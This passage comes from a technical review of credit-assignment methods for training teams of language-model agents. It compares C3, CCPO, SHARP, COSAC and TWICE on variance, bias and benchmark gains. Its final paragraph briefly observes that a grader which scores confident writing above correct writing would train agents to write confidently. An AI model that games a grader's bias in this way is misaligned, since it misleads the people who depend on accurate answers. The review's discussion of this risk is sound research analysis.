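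Another option is to train a critic to predict each message's value. Chen and colleagues trained one on 400 decision points from the two-agent chain and tested it on others. As a reference, they ranked each set of four alternatives using 16 new continuations per alternative. C3's ranking from four continuations correlated with the reference at 0.69, compared with 0.29 for the critic's. Two independent references correlated at only 0.73, so C3's score was close to the highest it could reasonably get.

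The critic had a harder task because it had to judge a plan without seeing what the solver would do with it, whereas C3 used 16 graded runs at each test point. The critic was also a small text encoder, and a larger model might have judged the plans better. However, the critic stayed well behind C3 even when it had four times as many training runs.

### Deleting an agent

CCPO uses a simpler counterfactual. It calculates the Thinker's credit by having the Solver answer the problem alone and subtracting the grade for that answer from the team's grade. This doesn't work for the Solver, because removing it would leave no answer, so CCPO bases the Solver's credit on a combination of the team's grade and the Solver's grade when working alone.

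Deletion measures how much having the Thinker changes the team's results, while C3 measures how one of the Thinker's messages compares with its other messages. Suppose the team succeeds 70% of the time with plan A and 50% with plan B, and the Thinker writes each equally often. C3's average credit is +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B if each plan is compared only with the other, or +0.1 and −0.1 if each is compared with the Thinker's average of 60%. If the solver succeeds 30% of the time alone, deletion gives +0.4 for A and +0.2 for B. If it succeeds 80% of the time alone, deletion gives −0.1 for A and −0.3 for B.

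A scores higher than B in every case, and deletion keeps the gap at its true size of 0.2. Deletion changes only the level of the scores, because it adds the same amount to every message's score at that point. Chen and colleagues call this amount a bias and prove that more runs don't reduce it. CCPO's developers prove that subtracting the Solver's solo grade leaves the average direction of learning unchanged, because that grade doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. Both proofs are right. The bias matters if a designer compares credit between agents or problems, for example to find the weakest member of a team, but it doesn't change which of its own messages an agent learns to prefer.

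Chen and colleagues measured the bias at 150 points in a three-agent team. At points where the alternatives differed in value and the final answer depended strongly on the first message, deletion shifted the credit up or down by an average of 0.20. Some of that shift must be sampling noise, since each value comes from comparing two averages over a limited number of runs.

Noise may be a bigger problem for CCPO than bias. Suppose the team succeeds 70% of the time and the Solver alone succeeds 60% of the time, independently. Subtracting the solo grade from the team's grade leaves a variance of 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45, because the solo run adds its own randomness. Subtracting the group's average grade, as GRPO already does with a shared reward, leaves a variance of only about 0.21. CCPO reshapes the difference before training, which may change this comparison.

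### Credit for a planner

Planners that hand out work to others are harder to credit, because everything they achieve goes through their workers. SHARP trains one model to play both roles. Its reward for each agent is a weighted sum of the team's grade, the agent's own credit and a score for using tools correctly. To find a worker's credit, SHARP masks that worker's part of the run and subtracts the resulting grade from the full run's grade.

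*Who Deserves the Reward?* describes this credit as based on the Shapley value, but the credit is only one of the many terms in the Shapley formula, the one in which the agent joins last. It is therefore a difference reward with the agent's absence as the default, and it gives no credit for redundant work.

The planner's credit is the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero:

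$$\text{credit}_{\text{planner}} = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} \max(\text{credit}_m,\, 0)$$

Here $M$ is the set of workers and $\lambda$ is a weight. Since grades are 0 or 1, no worker can have positive credit when the team fails. The planner's credit is then zero, even if it selected a worker that changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Only the shared part of the planner's reward reflects the failure.

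The formula can also discourage the planner from using helpful backups. Suppose each worker independently fails to find a necessary fact 10% of the time, like the robots that break down in 10% of rounds. Adding a second worker raises the team's success rate from 90% to 99%. But when $\lambda$ is 1, it lowers the planner's average credit from 0.90 to 0.09, because each worker has positive credit only when the other fails. If the weight on the team's grade is less than nine times the weight on the planner's credit, the planner gets a higher reward by using one worker, which lowers $G$. SHARP's reward for the planner is therefore not factored.

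A designer can avoid dividing credit by training only the planner and keeping the workers fixed. The workers then become part of the planner's environment, and the team's grade is the planner's reward. However, random variation in the workers' output still adds noise to that reward, and the workers don't improve.

### Predicting the grade instead of rerunning the task

Grading an answer can take a lot of computation, for example when it requires a long series of software tests. *COSAC* avoids extra grading by fitting a simple model of the reward to a batch of runs the team has already completed, then using that model to grade imaginary runs.

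Suppose agent 1 writes plan A or B equally often, and agent 2 then chooses solution C or D. From past grades, the model estimates that A adds 0.2 to the reward and B adds 0, while C adds 0.5 and D adds 0.1. Agent 2 picks C 80% of the time after plan A and 30% of the time after plan B. The expected reward is 0.62 after A and 0.22 after B, with an average of 0.42, so plan A's credit is 0.62 − 0.42 = +0.20. Half of this credit comes from A's own contribution and half from agent 2 choosing C more often after A.

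COSAC samples agent 2's response to each plan, which requires computation but no grades. Like C3, it keeps the earlier messages fixed and lets later agents respond. Its developers call the result the "Sequential Aristocrat Utility" and prove that it removes as much variation as possible from an agent's average reward when the subtracted term can depend only on earlier messages.

COSAC's weak point is its reward model, which has to describe messages in a form it can add up. For multiple-choice questions, it records only which option each agent picked. For code, it sorts messages into groups with similar text and treats messages in the same group as identical, even if one contains a fatal mistake.

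A model that adds up separate contributions also fails when only the combination matters. In one test, two agents each chose a number, and the team scored 1 if both numbers were odd or both were even, and −1 otherwise. With this model, the agents learned more slowly than with a shared reward. When the model also included a term for every pair of choices, they learned faster than with a shared reward, but the number of such terms grows quickly with the size of the team.

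### Giving both runs the same luck

C3 and CCPO both compare runs whose later events are independently random. Two equally good messages that each lead to a correct answer 60% of the time will still get different grades in 48% of comparisons if each is run once. A simulator avoids this by repeating the same random events in both runs. In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) found a way to do the same with a language model.

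A language model writes by scoring every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing one. One way to choose is to add a random number to each score and take the highest total. Surio and colleagues' method, TWICE, saves those random numbers, changes one decision, and reuses the same numbers for everything that follows. It labels the numbers by turn, line and position, so that later turns still get the same ones if the new message is longer than the old one.

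If the change makes little difference, the two runs tend to continue in the same way and get the same grade. The variance of the difference between them is

$$\text{Var}(\text{shared luck}) = (1-\rho)\,\text{Var}(\text{independent luck})$$

where $\rho$ measures how closely the two grades move together. In Surio and colleagues' tests, $\rho$ averaged 0.57, so sharing the luck removed more than half of the variance. For decisions that really mattered, the credit had the wrong sign 6.9% of the time, compared with 21.7% for a similar method with independent luck and 31.8% for GRPO's shared reward. They judged the true sign from 128 runs per decision.

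Runs can diverge in long tasks or when tools return different results each time. The credit is then still right on average, but the saving is smaller. Surio and colleagues tested a single agent that made several searches in a row, not a team. The idea should also work for teams, because the later agents in a team also choose their tokens at random.

### Does better credit train better teams?

The table shows how each method performed against a shared reward in its developers' own tests. The figures come from different tasks and models, so they don't show which method is best.

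| Method | What the counterfactual keeps | Extra cost | Shared reward | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | Earlier messages | Reruns of later agents, with grades | 74.5% on MATH500 | 82.8% |
| CCPO | The problem and the Solver | A graded solo answer | 51.8% to 78.0% on MATH500, four models | 53.4% to 79.4% |
| SHARP | The other workers | A graded run without each worker | 30.8 on average, four search benchmarks | 32.6 |
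| COSAC | Earlier messages | Reruns of later agents, without grades | 0.867 average training reward, ten coding tasks | 0.948 |
| TWICE | Earlier turns and later luck | 1.7 times as much text as GRPO | 37.4% on average, seven question sets | 42.7% |

C3's largest gain on mathematics was 8.28 points on MATH500 (95% confidence interval 7.48 to 9.08), compared with MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same score. Chen and colleagues trained the same two-agent team five times with each method. They found no clear difference on three other sets of problems. Messages were limited to 512 tokens. When Chen and colleagues raised the limit to 2,048, C3 reached 89.5% and MAGRPO 89.0%, while the untrained team already scored 88.5%. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from learning to finish within a tight limit.

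MAGRPO's training later collapsed under the longer limit, and its accuracy fell to 1.9%. C3's training did not collapse, but Chen and colleagues trained only one team per method in this setting, so it is unclear how often a collapse would happen. C3 also used 37% less text in training than MAPPO, a method with a central critic. For each problem, C3 wrote two plans and four solutions per plan, a total of 10 messages, while eight separate runs need 16.

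CCPO's results are less consistent. With GRPO, it beat a shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons across four models and five sets of problems. On a set of 40 problems, one model's score rose by 15 points, or only six problems, and another's fell by 12.5 points, or five problems. With a different training algorithm, CCPO won four of ten comparisons, tied three and lost three. Each result in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* comes from one training run, and CCPO used more computation than the shared reward.

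SHARP's gain of 1.8 points is over MATPO, the strongest rival in its tests, which also trains a planner and workers but gives them all the same reward. Better credit can't explain all of that gain, because SHARP adds a reward for using tools correctly. One task accounts for 81% of COSAC's gain on coding. Without that task, COSAC still reduced the average shortfall from the maximum reward during training by 24%. Across the ten tasks, COSAC won four, tied two and lost four, and it reached the same final reward as the method it was compared with in 22 of 30 runs.

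TWICE's test separates the causes of its 5.3-point gain more clearly. Doubling the number of GRPO's runs raised the average by only 0.7 points, so extra computation explains little of the gain. A method that also reran the task from each decision, using the same amount of text as TWICE but independent randomness, reached 40.3%. Sharing the randomness therefore added about 2.4 points.

The closest thing to an independent test of C3 comes from COSAC's developers, whose own method competes with it. They used a simple task with known rewards, in which each agent picked one of four actions after seeing the earlier choices. Every method was allowed the same number of grades. The table shows each method's average shortfall from the best possible reward, so lower is better.

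| Agents | Shared reward | C3 | COSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.244 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.255 | 0.115 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.273 | 0.102 |

C3 came last at every size, although its credit was much more accurate than the shared reward's in a separate test with 16 agents. It used so many grades to measure each message that few were left for improving the policies. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' results, but C3 needed no extra grades in their test. They also gave every method eight graded runs per problem, but they used each solver's answers to credit both the planner and the solver. The budget in the COSAC test counts only grades, so it leaves out COSAC's own reruns, even though generating text with a language model often takes more compute than checking the answer.

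A plain shared reward did best with two agents and was about level with COSAC at four. *COSAC* trained teams of four small language models on science questions. When the reward depended on each agent's own answer being correct, the shared reward scored 0.922 and COSAC 0.903, a difference within the margin of error. When the agents had to agree on the correct answer, COSAC scored higher, at 0.910 compared with 0.838. Ben-Gal and Tong's experiments, described earlier, similarly showed no clear advantage for contribution signals with three agents and a clear one with nine.

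Most of these papers are preprints, and their main tests used models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The trained teams mostly had two to four members. Nearly all the tasks had answers that a program could check, such as a number, a short phrase or code that passes its tests. Many other jobs, such as writing a report, have no such check, so another language model may have to grade them. If that grader is inconsistent, its errors add to $\sigma^2$ and every message needs more reruns. If it consistently scores confident writing higher than correct writing, more accurate credit will train each agent to write confidently.
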